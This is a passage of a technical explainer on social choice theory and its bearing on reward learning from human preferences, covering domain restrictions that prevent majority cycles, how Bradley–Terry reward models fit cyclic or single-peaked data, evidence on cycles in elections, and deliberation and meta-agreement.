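Raters may consider two responses equally good. Sen's theorem covers such ties if tied options count as occupying both positions. Suppose one rater has the ranking FPR, another has PRF, and a third ranks R first and F and P equal. P beats R and R beats F, each by two to one, but F and P tie, so the majority relation is not transitive. No rater places F strictly between the other two responses, but F counts as both middle and worst for the third rater because of the tie, so the profile isn't value-restricted.

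In *Necessary and sufficient conditions for rational choice under majority decision*, Sen and Pattanaik (1969) studied two further conditions that matter when rankings contain ties. One of them, limited agreement, requires that any three options include a pair, x and y, where every voter likes x at least as much as y. For example, raters may disagree about a refusal (R) but all consider the full answer (F) at least as good as the partial one (P). P then cannot beat F, which rules out a cycle in one direction. F also does at least as well as P against R, so R cannot beat F while losing to P, which rules out a cycle in the other direction.

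The other condition, extremal restriction, suits a group made up of opposed camps. If any voter ranks three options xyz, then every voter who prefers z to x must have the opposite ranking, zyx. A group of raters with the rankings FPR and RPF satisfies the condition, and it still does after adding raters who are indifferent between F and R, wherever they place P. Adding a rater with the ranking RFP would violate it, because that rater prefers R to F but does not have the ranking RPF.

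When all rankings are strict, both conditions are special cases of value restriction. If everyone prefers x to y, then y is never the best of any three options that include both. Extremal restriction allows at most two rankings of any three options, and violating value restriction takes at least three. When voters may have ties, both conditions allow some lists that value restriction excludes. Sen and Pattanaik proved that a list then rules out strict majority cycles, for any number of voters, if and only if every set of three options satisfies at least one of the three conditions.

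Extremal restriction alone is necessary and sufficient for a stronger guarantee, that the whole majority relation, ties included, is transitive for any number of voters. Transitivity fails in the single-peaked profile where two raters rank MSL and two rank LMS, because S ties with L and L ties with M, although everyone prefers M to S. The two rankings disagree about M and L without being exact opposites, so they violate extremal restriction.

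### Counting opposed rankings

The conditions so far depend only on which rankings occur, not on how many voters hold each one, so a single rater with an unusual ranking can violate them, even among thousands. Gaertner contrasts these qualitative conditions with number-specific ones, which depend on how voters are distributed over the rankings.

The sociologist Scott Feld and the political scientist Bernard Grofman used the fact that opposite rankings cancel. A voter who ranks the options FPR and one who ranks them RPF disagree about every pair of options, so removing both voters leaves every majority margin unchanged. Feld and Grofman's condition, net value restriction, applies Sen's condition only to the voters who remain after as many of these opposed voters as possible have been removed in pairs. With more than three options, an analyst applies the test separately to each set of three.

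Suppose two raters join the seven in the earlier example, one with the ranking PFR and one with PRF. All six rankings now occur, so value restriction fails completely. The two FPR raters cancel two of the three RPF raters, FRP cancels PRF, and RFP cancels PFR. This leaves one RPF rater, so the majority ranking of all nine raters is RPF, with each comparison decided by five votes to four.

Net value restriction is sufficient but still not necessary. If the remaining voters do form Condorcet's pattern, let a, b and c be the numbers with the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB. A cycle then occurs only if

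a + c > b, a + b > c and b + c > a.

These inequalities mean that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. They all hold exactly when each ranking has less than half of the remaining voters. Elsholtz and List prove that there is a majority cycle if and only if, for some three options, cancellation leaves all three rankings of one pattern, each with less than half of the remaining voters. *The extended Condorcet condition* also expresses transitivity as a system of linear inequalities and derives restrictions on voters' preferences from it.

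Counting voters is more accurate than checking which rankings occur in an existing data set. The result is guaranteed to hold for future data only if the proportions of voters with each ranking stay close enough to those observed. In the example with nine raters, changing one rater's ranking from RPF to FPR would reverse all three majority preferences.

### Rules other than majority voting

Arrow's conditions can sometimes be satisfied even when majority rule produces a cycle, because another rule may work. Suppose there are two voters and the only permitted rankings are those in Condorcet's paradox, ABC, BCA and CAB. One rule ranks A above C if at least one voter does, and C above A otherwise. It ranks B above A and C above B under the same condition, and reverses each pair otherwise. If the voters hold ABC and BCA, the result is BAC. ABC and CAB give ACB, and BCA and CAB give CBA. If the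 voters agree, the rule returns their shared ranking. The rule treats each pair separately, respects unanimity and has no dictator, so it satisfies all of Arrow's conditions on this domain.

The rule extends to three voters by ignoring the third, which still satisfies Arrow's conditions. Kalai and Muller (1977), in *Characterization of Domains Admitting Nondictatorial Social Welfare Functions and Nonmanipulable Voting Procedures*, proved a general result for cases where all voters choose strict rankings from the same list and the collective ranking must also be strict. A non-dictatorial rule that satisfies Arrow's other conditions exists for any given number of voters above two if and only if one exists for two.

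Their exact condition on the list concerns when a voter's power to decide one pair also gives that voter power to decide another. A voter is decisive for x over y if the group ranks x above y whenever that voter does. Suppose voter 1 is decisive for x over y, and the list contains both xyz and yzx. If voter 1 holds xyz and voter 2 holds yzx, the group ranks x above y because voter 1 does, and y above z because both voters do. It must therefore rank x above z, although only voter 1 does. By independence, voter 1 is also decisive for x over z.

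When every ranking is available, steps of this kind extend one voter's power to every pair, which is how proofs of Arrow's theorem produce a dictator. On a single-peaked domain, the power can stop short of some pairs. Suppose a voter is decisive for x over y whenever x lies to the left of y. If both xyz and yzx are single-peaked, y must lie between x and z, so z is further to the right. The step then makes the voter decisive for x over z, where x is again the option on the left. The voter never becomes decisive for an option over one to its left. With two voters, this leads to a rule that ranks the left option higher whenever either voter does, which is equivalent to a majority vote with a phantom third voter at the left end.

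### How much variety brings back the dictator

Many realistic restrictions leave so much variety that decisiveness spreads to every disputed pair. Kalai, Muller and Satterthwaite (1979), in *Social welfare functions when preferences are convex, strictly monotonic, and continuous*, showed that this happens with ordinary economic preferences over public goods. Their result relies on the general concept of a saturating domain. A pair of options is trivial if the restriction forces everyone to rank it the same way. A domain in which everyone has the same permitted rankings is saturating if it has at least two non-trivial pairs and any two non-trivial pairs are connected by a chain of free triples. A triple is free if people may rank its options in any order, including with ties, and neighbouring triples in the chain share two options.

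By Arrow's theorem, each free triple has a local dictator. Two neighbouring triples must have the same dictator, because two different people could not both prevail when they disagreed about the shared pair. The chains connect all the non-trivial pairs, so the same person is the dictator on all of them. Everyone agrees on the trivial pairs, so that person prevails there too.

Suppose a town chooses how many parks and clinics to build, and all residents prefer more of each. Their preferences are also continuous and convex, which means that a mixture of two bundles is at least as good as the worse of the two. These assumptions make some pairs trivial, since everyone prefers three parks and three clinics to two of each. But consider three bundles, written as (parks, clinics):

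(1, 6), (2, 3), (6, 1).

A resident who cares only about the total number of facilities ranks (2, 3) last, while one who cares mainly about having enough of both may rank it first. Other permissible preferences give every remaining order, so the three bundles form a free triple. *Arrovian Social Choice Theory on Economic Domains* (Le Breton and Weymark, 2002) shows how to connect any two disputed pairs, using extra bundles that contain a lot of one good and none of the other. The domain is therefore saturating, so any rule that satisfies independence and weak Pareto must have a dictator, even though the residents' preferences are far from arbitrary.

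Whether majorities are consistent depends on the available options as well as on preferences. If the town has a fixed budget, spends all of it and faces constant prices, the affordable bundles lie on a straight line. Residents with strictly convex preferences, who strictly favour mixtures, then have single-peaked preferences along that line, so majority voting gives consistent results. The impossibility returns when the rule must rank bundles for every possible budget.

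A similar change occurs with linear preferences, where each resident will always exchange one good for another at the same rate. With two goods, the town can adopt the ranking of the resident with the median rate, because residents ordered by their rates are in effect single-crossing. With three goods, Le Breton and Weymark report that the domain is saturating, so any rule that meets Arrow's other conditions is again a dictatorship. They reach the same conclusion for preferences based on distance from an ideal point in two or more dimensions. Replacing majority voting with another rule therefore cannot remove the cycles that occur in such spaces without giving up one of Arrow's other conditions.

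## The structure that a reward model assumes

The conditions for consistent majorities apply to raters' full rankings, which a developer rarely has. In standard reward learning, the developer pools the labels of all raters, and the fitted rewards depend only on how often each response beat each of the others. Let p(A, B) be the share of raters who prefer response A to response B, so p(B, A) = 1 − p(A, B). One reward number per response can reproduce these shares only if the shares satisfy certain constraints.

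### Four conditions on pooled preferences

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the odds that a rater prefers A to B are e^(r(A) − r(B)), where r is the reward, so the odds of A over C equal the odds of A over B times the odds of B over C. If 60% of raters prefer A to B (odds of 1.5) and 70% prefer B to C (odds of 2.33), the model implies that 78% prefer A to C (odds of 3.5).

Weaker conditions come from research on dueling bandits, which are algorithms that look for the best of several options by comparing two at a time. *The Sampling Complexity of Condorcet Winner Identification in Dueling Bandits* (2026) puts them in order of strength. If there are no ties, each condition in this table implies the ones below it:

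| Condition | What it requires if majorities prefer A to B and B to C | p(A, C) if p(A, B) = 60% and p(B, C) = 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | The odds multiply | Exactly 78% |
| Strong stochastic transitivity | p(A, C) is at least as large as both other shares | At least 70% |
| Weak stochastic transitivity | p(A, C) is more than half | More than 50% |
| A Condorcet winner exists | Some response beats every other | Any share, if a fourth response beats all three |

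The last two conditions differ only when there are at least four responses. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which 53%, 52% and 51% of raters prefer one response to each of three others, and those three form a cycle. The first response is a Condorcet winner, but the cycle violates weak stochastic transitivity.

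Strong stochastic transitivity often fails in practice. *Relative Upper Confidence Bound for the K-Armed Dueling Bandit Problem* (2013) compared methods of ranking search results and found violations in every problem in its experiments. *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (2018) describes a relaxed version, in which the share for A and C can be up to γ times closer to one half than whichever of the other two shares is farther from it. With shares of 60%, 70% and 55%, γ would have to be at least 4.

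Single-peakedness and value restriction guarantee only weak stochastic transitivity, and only when there are no ties. In the earlier example of five raters who compared short, medium and long answers, 60% preferred medium to long, 60% preferred long to short, and 60% preferred medium to short. Under Bradley–Terry, the first two figures imply that 69% would prefer medium to short. Raters can therefore have single-peaked preferences that no set of Bradley–Terry rewards reproduces.

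### How rewards hide a cycle

Suppose three equal groups of raters hold the three rankings in Condorcet's paradox, ABC, BCA and CAB, so that the pooled data form a cycle at two to one. If the developer compares every pair equally often, the fitted Bradley–Terry rewards satisfy one equation for each response A:

Σ σ(r(A) − r(X)) = Σ p(A, X), where both sums run over every other response X.

For each response, the model predicts the same total number of wins as in the data. Here, each response wins two-thirds of its comparisons with one rival and one-third with the other, which makes half overall. Equal rewards predict this, and they are the only solution, apart from adding the same constant to every reward.

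The developer therefore gets three equal rewards, as if every rater had tossed a coin. The cycle does worsen the fit. The average loss per label (the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the recorded choice) is 0.69, whereas a model that predicted the true shares would get 0.64. But the loss would also stay high if the reward model were too crude, so a developer has to look at the pairwise shares to find the cycle.

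If the developer compares some pairs more often than others, a reward model fitted to the cycle can produce a spurious ranking. Suppose the data contain twice as many comparisons of A with B as of each other pair. The fitted rewards are then about 0.13 for A, 0 for C and −0.13 for B. A gets the highest reward because the developer compared it more often with B, which it beats, than with C. The model predicts that 53% of raters prefer A to C, although two-thirds prefer C.

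The cycle can occur even when raters do not make the same choice every time. If each group follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly, with rewards of 4, 2 and 0 for its first, second and third choices, the pooled preferences still form a cycle, with majorities of about 59%. The Bradley–Terry model can therefore describe each group correctly but fail to describe their pooled preferences.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, separate the two parts of such data. They convert each share into log odds and apply a theorem that splits any such scores uniquely into a difference between two rewards and a cyclic remainder that averages to zero for every response. In the example with three groups, the log odds are 0.69 around the whole cycle. Each response has +0.69 against one rival and −0.69 against the other, and these average to zero, so the reward part is zero and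 the remainder equals the log odds. Huang and colleagues train a model with both parts and report that it predicts preferences somewhat better than a Bradley–Terry model (by 1.23 percentage points in one comparison). A gain of that size is weak evidence of cycles among raters, because the cyclic part also makes the model more flexible.

### When rewards can match majorities

A developer may not need rewards that reproduce exact percentages. Liu and colleagues require only that r(A) > r(B) whenever more than half of raters prefer A to B. They prove that, without ties, such rewards exist if and only if the majority relation has no Condorcet cycle.

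No rewards can fit a cycle, because they would have to satisfy r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A). Conversely, if there is no cycle, some response beats all the others. Otherwise, every response would lose to another, and moving repeatedly from a response to one that beats it would eventually lead back to an earlier response, completing a cycle. Removing the winner and repeating the argument on the remaining responses, as with single-peaked profiles, ranks all the responses, and the rewards can follow that ranking.

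The theorem covers every way of assigning numbers to responses, so it applies to neural networks of any size. Rewards that match every majority exist if the number of raters is odd and their rankings are value-restricted. Methods such as Nash learning from human feedback and maximal lotteries do not need such a restriction, because they use the pairwise shares directly and can choose among responses at random.

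### How likely a cycle is

For three responses, Liu and colleagues estimate by simulation that about 6% of all the ways to divide a population among the six possible rankings produce a cycle. They also prove that, under the Luce model with a fixed number of raters, at least three, the probability of no cycle falls exponentially as the number of responses grows, so a cycle is almost certain when there are many. In this model, each response i has a positive weight λᵢ. A rater picks a first choice with probability proportional to the weights, then picks each later choice the same way from the remaining responses. The proof assumes that raters rank independently and that the weights stay between two fixed positive limits.

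The proof divides the responses into separate groups of three. Suppose that the largest weight is at most k times the smallest. A rater then has any given ranking of three responses with probability at least 1/(6k²). So n raters hold any particular combination of rankings, including one that makes a cycle, with probability at least (1/(6k²))ⁿ. The groups of three are independent of each other, so for m responses

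probability of no cycle ≤ (1 − (1/(6k²))ⁿ)^(m/3), with m/3 rounded down.

Four raters cannot produce a strict cycle over three responses, so the four-rater case uses groups of four responses. With three raters and equal weights, each group of three responses has a cycle with probability 1/18. The chance of at least one cycle is therefore at least about 44% for 30 responses and 99.7% for 300.

The guarantee is much weaker when weights differ. If one response may have twice the weight of another, the formula guarantees at least a 50% chance of a cycle only once there are about 29,000 responses for three raters, or 17 million for five. The formula gives a lower bound, so the true chance may be far higher.

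The Luce model assigns weights to responses rather than to rankings, but because all the weights are positive, every ranking is possible. This rules out the restrictions that prevent cycles. For example, if preferences are single-peaked on a given line, no rater ranks the middle one of three responses last. Under the Luce model, such rankings have a positive probability that does not shrink as responses are added. If an odd number of raters all have single-peaked preferences on the same line, a cycle cannot occur, however many responses there are.

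A second, equally important premise of the Luce model is that a rater's opinion of one response carries no information about their opinion of another. The model treats two answers that differ only by a comma as unrelated, so each additional paraphrase adds another independent chance of a cycle. Real raters' opinions of different responses are related, since a rater who dislikes long answers will dislike most of them.

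The result also applies to small panels of raters, not to the population they come from. Under the Luce model, a rater prefers i to j with probability λᵢ/(λᵢ + λⱼ), which is the Bradley–Terry formula with reward log λᵢ. The population therefore satisfies the strictest of the four conditions. If three responses have weights of 4, 2 and 1, 67% of the population prefers the first to the second, 67% the second to the third, and 80% the first to the third. Three raters drawn from this population produce a cycle about 2.5% of the time, and a panel of thousands almost never does. Cycles among many responses appear because of sampling noise in small panels, since the population itself has no cycles. The exception is when the weights are equal, because the population is then exactly tied on every pair and any majority in a panel is due to chance.

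The theorem shows that a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of responses grows, with the number of annotators fixed. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) instead cites it as showing that a cycle becomes almost certain as the pool of annotators grows. The difference matters in practice because a developer who hires more raters gets closer to the population's preferences.

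Liu and colleagues prove a similar result for the weakest condition. With n raters and m responses, the probability that a Condorcet winner exists shrinks in proportion to m^(1 − n/⌈n/2⌉), apart from logarithmic factors, where ⌈n/2⌉ is n/2 rounded up. For three raters this is 1/√m, so a hundred times as many responses makes a winner about a tenth as likely. The probability still goes to zero if a small enough minority of the raters have arbitrary preferences, so a few single-peaked raters would not prevent this. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that raters usually rank only a few responses, and the limits are not very informative for such small numbers.

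### A restriction that reward learning does not use

Even when rewards that match every majority exist, the usual fitting procedure may not find them. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, give an example in which five people rank three colours:

| Number of people | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Red | Green | Blue |
| 3 | Blue | Red | Green |

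The profile is single-peaked on the line green, red, blue. Blue beats each of the other colours by three to two, and it is the median of the five favourites. But its Borda count is 6, while red's is 7 and green's is 2.

In 2024 Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that standard Bradley–Terry rewards rank responses by their Borda counts, and *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* gives a further proof. The result requires that the data cover all pairs equally and that each response be free to have any reward. Under these conditions, the fitted rewards make each response's predicted wins equal its wins in the data. Predicted wins increase with reward, so a response with more wins in the data must have a higher reward. Total wins are the same as the Borda count, because a response gets one point from each rater for every response ranked below it.

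In the colour example, the fitted rewards are about 1.55 for red, 1.24 for blue and 0 for green. The reward model predicts that 58% of people prefer red to blue, but 40% actually do. A language model trained on these rewards would always answer "red" if nothing else constrained it. Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the original model, but Maura-Rivero and colleagues assume that this penalty is negligible.

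Red has the highest reward because everyone prefers it to green, and those wins outweigh its narrow loss to blue. Without green, which nobody ranks first, blue would have the higher reward. Blue would also have the highest reward if the developer compared red with blue more than twice as often as each of the other pairs, even if nobody's preferences changed.

Strong stochastic transitivity would have prevented the error. Suppose that it holds and that a majority prefers A to B. Then A does at least as well as B against any third response C:

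- If A and B both beat C, the condition applied to A, B, C gives p(A, C) ≥ p(B, C).
- If C beats both, the condition applied to C, A, B gives p(C, B) ≥ p(C, A), which is the same inequality.
- If A beats C and C beats B, then A does better directly.

A therefore has more total wins than B, so the Borda ranking agrees with the majority ranking. In the colour example, the majority order is blue, red, green, and everyone prefers red to green, so strong stochastic transitivity would require everyone to prefer blue to green, but only 60% do. The single-peaked line guarantees a consistent majority ranking, but a Borda count does not use the line. *Relative Upper Confidence Bound for the K-Armed Dueling Bandit Problem* describes a related danger in search, where an algorithm that assumes too strict a form of transitivity can settle on the Borda winner instead of the Condorcet winner.

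Someone who values broad acceptability might prefer red, because all five people rank it first or second, while two rank blue last. But red's advantage depends on whether green is in the data and how often the developer asks about it. The Borda count also does not reliably measure how much people benefit. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, construct a case in which the option with the highest total utility loses on Borda count, because rankings do not record how strongly anyone prefers one option to another.

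*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* also reports a more favourable result by Xiao and colleagues (2025). If a single rater labels each pair, reward learning agrees with the majority and selects the Condorcet winner. If "majority" refers to the recorded labels, this follows because, with one label per pair and no cycle, the best response wins all its comparisons, the next wins all but one, and so on, so the Borda and majority rankings are the same.

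But one person's label may differ from the majority preference of the population. Suppose that we draw a person at random from the five, separately for each pair of colours, to label that pair. Red wins both its comparisons 40% of the time, blue wins both of its comparisons 36% of the time, and the labels form a cycle the remaining 24% of the time. The labels have a Condorcet winner more often than not, but it is more likely to be red than blue.

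### Rewards built from features

Real reward models compute the reward from features of the response, so a change that raises one response's reward also moves others. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies the simplest case, which it calls linear social choice. As in the work of Kleine Buening and colleagues, each response c has a known feature vector x_c and a reward ⟨θ, x_c⟩ for some weights θ. Each voter also ranks responses by a linear reward with private weights. The aggregation rule has to combine the voters' rankings into one ranking that some θ can produce.

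Linearity excludes many rankings. With two features, at most 20 of the 120 rankings of five responses are possible, and at most 90 of the 3.6 million rankings of ten. Cycles can still occur, because if three responses form a triangle in a two-dimensional feature space, different weights can produce all six rankings, including those in Condorcet's paradox.

Ge and colleagues considered two requirements: Pareto optimality, which is Arrow's requirement that the result respect unanimity, and pairwise majority consistency, which requires the rule to return any feasible ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) states their main negative result, that a rule that chooses θ by minimising a total loss over comparisons fails both requirements for a broad class of convex losses, including the one used in Bradley–Terry fitting. With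 a free reward for each response and equal coverage of pairs, reward learning always respects unanimity, because a response that everyone prefers to another has the higher Borda count, but with linear rewards this is no longer guaranteed.

A small example shows how. Suppose that responses have two features, detail and accuracy. Two of three raters want more detail and one wants less, with weights of +1, +1 and −1. All three also want more accuracy, with a small weight of 0.1. They label seven pairs:

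- In five pairs, one response has one more unit of detail, and two of the three raters prefer it.
- In one pair, one response has ten more units of both detail and accuracy, and the same two raters prefer it.
- In one pair, one response has one more unit of accuracy, and all three raters prefer it.

The fitted weights are about +0.24 for detail and −0.14 for accuracy. The reward model therefore scores the less accurate response higher in the last pair, even though every rater preferred the more accurate one.

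The cause is the Bradley–Terry assumption that larger differences in reward produce larger majorities. A two-to-one majority corresponds to a reward difference of 0.69, so fitting the first five pairs requires a weight of about 0.69 on detail. With that weight, the sixth pair would have a reward difference of at least 6.9 unless the weight on accuracy were negative. But the raters also split two to one on the sixth pair, because the rater who dislikes detail dislikes any amount of it. A negative weight on accuracy reduces the mismatch by making the sixth pair's reward difference smaller.

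The raters in this example even satisfy a domain restriction. They are single-crossing when ordered by how much detail they want relative to accuracy, like the residents with linear preferences over two goods, so the middle rater's ranking is the majority ranking. That rater's weights of 1 and 0.1 give a linear reward that agrees with every majority, and a rule that selected the middle rater would find this reward.

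Two later papers modify this setting. In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026), the rule receives only a partial list of comparisons from each voter, which is also all that most developers have. Linear rewards cannot produce most rankings once responses sufficiently outnumber features, so *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) adds a separate correction to each response's reward and looks for the smallest corrections that satisfy Pareto optimality and pairwise majority consistency. Large enough corrections can produce any ranking, but none can make the rewards agree with a majority relation that has a cycle.

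## Single-peakedness among voters and after deliberation

Political scientists have more complete rankings to study than AI developers do, because some elections and surveys ask people to rank several candidates or policies. In large electorates these rankings almost never fit a single line exactly. Majority cycles are still rare, much rarer than they would be if voters ranked at random.

### Rankings in large elections

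When a large electorate ranks three or more candidates, at least three of them will nearly always be ranked last by some voter, and then no ordering of the candidates along a line makes every ballot single-peaked. It is more useful to ask how close a profile comes to being single-peaked.

In 1969 the political scientist Richard Niemi suggested counting the largest share of voters whose rankings all fit one line. *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin and colleagues, 2013) calls this share S. Every strict ranking of k options fits the same share of the possible lines, 2ᵏ⁻¹/k!, so the best line must fit at least that share of the voters. This minimum is 67% for three options, 33% for four and 13% for five, so a score of 70% is poor for three options but high for five.

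Sui, Francois-Nienaber and Boutilier (2013), in *Multi-Dimensional Single-Peaked Consistency and Its Approximations*, looked for the lines that best fit the ballots from two Irish elections. They found that preferences were far from single-peaked on any one line. Even looser versions of the condition, which allow some errors, accounted for at most about half of the voters. With two lines, the shares were 66% in one election and 47% in the other, but the two-dimensional condition does not prevent cycles. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) describes this as the only known study to have measured how far real elections are from being single-peaked.

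### How often majorities cycle

Most elections ask voters only for their first choice, which is too little information to show whether majorities cycle. Van Deemen (2014), in *On the empirical relevance of Condorcet’s paradox*, reviewed 47 studies covering 265 elections and concluded that the practical importance of these cycles was still unsettled. Kurrild-Klitgaard (2001), in *An Empirical Example of the Condorcet Paradox of Voting*, found at least one clear case in a large electorate, using a poll that asked Danish voters to compare possible prime ministers in pairs.

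Such cases look exceptional in newer data. Barbaro and Kurella (2025), in *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox*, examined 253 electoral polls from 59 countries and found no robust evidence of a cycle in any of them. An earlier version of the paper reported a single exception, probably the 2017 Dutch election, which has its own section in the supplement.

For comparison, suppose every voter picks one of the six rankings of three options at random. Social choice theorists call this model impartial culture. The probability of a cycle approaches 8.8% as the electorate grows, and is higher with more options. So 253 large elections of this kind would produce about 22 cycles even if each had only three options.

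This is the equal-weights case of the Luce model, in which the population is evenly split on every pair and chance decides each majority, however many people vote. Regenwetter and colleagues (2002) instead used preference distributions modelled on surveys. They also examined the risk that the majority in a sample may differ from the majority in the population even when neither has a cycle.

Cycles can be rare even though few electorates are close to single-peaked, because avoiding a cycle requires much less structure than single-peakedness. Three voters with the rankings ABC, ACB and BCA have the lowest possible S for three options, yet the majority ranking is ABC. List and colleagues simulated a million random profiles of three options and found that a Condorcet winner was more likely when S was higher.

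Even when S is high, a very small group of voters whose rankings are not single-peaked can create a majority cycle if some pairwise votes are close. Suppose that 495 voters have the ranking ABC, 495 have BCA and ten have CAB. On the line A, B, C, all but the last ten rankings are single-peaked, which is 99%. The two large groups split evenly on A against B and on A against C, so the ten remaining voters decide both. A beats B and C beats A, each by 505 votes to 495, and B beats C by 990 to 10, which completes the cycle.

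### Agreeing on what a question is about

If preferences do not start out single-peaked, discussion might make them so. John Dryzek and Christian List argued in 2003 that people who still disagree about what to do may come to agree on what the choice is about. List calls this meta-agreement.

List and colleagues illustrate the idea with energy policy. People discussing how to generate electricity may come to see the choice as a trade-off between cost and the environment. They may then learn that coal is cheap but dirty, gas is cleaner but costs more, and wind is the cleanest and most expensive. This places the options on a line. Finally, each person forms single-peaked preferences along that line. Someone who cares most about the environment will rank wind first, gas second and coal last, while someone who cares most about cost will rank them in reverse.

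Preferences could also become more single-peaked with less thought. If politicians' rankings already fit a line, voters who copy the politicians they trust will have rankings that fit it too.

### Evidence from deliberative polls

List and colleagues used deliberative polls to test whether discussion has this effect. In a deliberative poll, researchers interview a random sample of the public, invite them to a weekend of discussion, and ask them the same questions again afterward. Participants receive balanced briefing materials, talk in randomly assigned small groups with neutral moderators, and question panels of experts and policymakers.

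The study used nine polls with 2,000 participants in total, who ranked three to five options on 13 issues. Six polls asked customers of Texas electricity companies how to meet demand, and three of these also asked about broader goals, such as low cost and reliability. The other three polls covered Australia's head of state, the British monarchy, and two local issues in New Haven, Connecticut: the future of the airport and whether towns should share property-tax revenue.

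Because the minimum S depends on the number of options, List and colleagues also calculated an adjusted score, which is 0 at the minimum and 1 when every ranking fits the line. The averages were:

| Issues | S before | S after | Adjusted score before | Adjusted score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little discussed beforehand: electricity policies and revenue sharing (7) | 49% | 63% | 0.23 | 0.44 |
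| Moderately familiar: electricity goals (3) | 31% | 42% | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| Widely discussed beforehand: the airport, the monarchy and Australia's head of state (3) | 75% | 74% | 0.27 | 0.25 |

S rose by 10 percentage points on average. The largest rise, from 52% to 80%, was for revenue sharing, where the options had a natural order from full local control to compulsory sharing. The widely discussed issues showed no overall gain, which List and colleagues had predicted, reasoning that people had already deliberated about them informally. But the adjusted scores for these issues started low, so they had plenty of room to rise.

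Even after the discussions, most of the groups were far from single-peaked. All 13 issues nevertheless had a Condorcet winner both before and after, including one for which S was initially only 24%. The discussions changed the Condorcet winner on eight issues.

S rose on 11 of the 13 issues, but participants did not simply converge on the same favourite. List and colleagues measured agreement on a favourite by squaring the share of participants who favoured each option and adding the squares, which gives 1 if everyone has the same favourite. This index fell on nine of the issues.

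Learning seems to have played a part. On the ten issues with usable knowledge questions, S rose by 15 points among participants who knew more at the end and by 5 points among those who knew less. These groups may have differed in other ways, such as interest in politics. There is better evidence from New Haven that the discussions themselves mattered. Half of the participants there discussed the airport first, and the other half discussed revenue sharing first. In each half, most or all of the rise in S on revenue sharing came in the period when that half discussed it.

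### Other explanations for the rise

The published counts suggest that part of the increase came from more participants settling on a single favourite. In three of the Texas polls, 451 of 678 participants had a single favourite among the electricity policies before the weekend, compared with 655 afterwards. The number whose rankings fitted the best line rose from about 264 to 355, but fell from 59% to 54% as a share of participants with a single favourite.

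The same adjustment reduces the average rise across all 13 issues from 10 points to about 5. The adjustment is approximate, since some participants with joint favourites may have counted as fitting the line. For revenue sharing, the adjusted share still rises from 57% to 82%.

Rankings may also fit a line well because people dislike the same options. For one Texas company, the best-fitting line ran from new fossil-fuel plants, through wind and solar power and then conservation, to buying electricity from elsewhere. No quantity obviously increases along this line, but after the weekend, 180 of the 224 participants with a single favourite chose one of the two middle options. If everyone preferred both middle options to both end options, all the rankings would fit this line, whichever way people ordered each pair. The agreement index would not detect this consensus because it counts only first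 choices.

Revenue sharing is the strongest case for meta-agreement in the study because it showed the largest rise in single-peakedness and its best line matched the natural order of the options.

### Objections to meta-agreement

Ottonelli and Porello (2012), in *On the elusive notion of meta-agreement*, accept that deliberation may make preferences more single-peaked but doubt that meta-agreement is the cause. They argue that this explanation requires much more agreement than its supporters recognise.

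People must first agree on two opposed values. If they judged policies only by security and agreed on which were more secure, they would all rank them the same way. With two values, such as productivity and fairness, the options form a line only if every gain in one means a loss in the other. In the energy example, an oil plant that was both dirtier and more expensive than gas would have no clear place on the line between coal and wind.

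People must also agree on the facts, including what each policy would achieve. Ottonelli and Porello point out that in many political disputes, people share a goal but disagree about how to reach it.

Ottonelli and Porello conclude that meta-agreement may be harder to reach than agreement on the ranking itself. For example, different strands of feminist and liberal thought have all supported gender quotas in the name of equality, but have meant different things by "equality". They also consider meta-agreement hostile to pluralism because it requires everyone to describe the issue in the same terms, turns different values into opposite ones, and makes anyone whose ranking does not fit the line look irrational.

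Not everyone has to agree for the theory to apply, since even a partial increase in S makes cycles less likely. In deliberative polls, S usually rose while agreement on first choices fell, so a shared structure was no harder to achieve than a shared favourite. But S measures only whether rankings fit a line, and people may reach such rankings without describing the issue in the same way.

The economist Jonathan Aldred gave the example of someone who likes very long and very short hair but nothing in between, and so does not have single-peaked preferences over length. Supporters can reply that this person is really judging haircuts by something else, such as how youthful they look. This reply saves the theory but makes it harder to test, because supporters can treat any ranking that breaks the pattern as evidence that people did not really agree on the dimension.

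In *Meta-agreement and Rational Single-Peaked Preferences*, Roy and Abou Zeid (2023) argue that rankings that are not single-peaked can be rational even after meta-agreement, for example when two goods are worth less together than each is alone. If a town can spend its transport budget on a tram, on buses, or on half of each, residents may agree that the mixed plan lies between the other two and still prefer either complete system to two unfinished ones.

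In computer simulations, Rafiee Rad and Roy (2021), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and Coherent Aggregation*, found that rational deliberation tends to move groups towards single-plateaued preferences, in which a voter may have several tied favourites next to each other on the line. They argue that the explanation based on meta-agreement does not carry over to these preferences.

### AI-mediated deliberation

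Language models can now do some of the work of a human mediator. The best-known system is the Habermas Machine, which Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented in 2024. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, describe how it works:

1. Members of a small group each write an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
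2. A language model drafts many possible group statements.
3. A reward model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combines the predicted rankings to select the statements that the group sees.
4. The members rank these statements and write critiques of the winner.
5. The system drafts revised statements, and the members rank those and then choose between the original and revised winners.

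The system does not assume that preferences are single-peaked. Its voting rule, the Schulze method, selects the Condorcet winner if there is one and still gives a result if majorities cycle.

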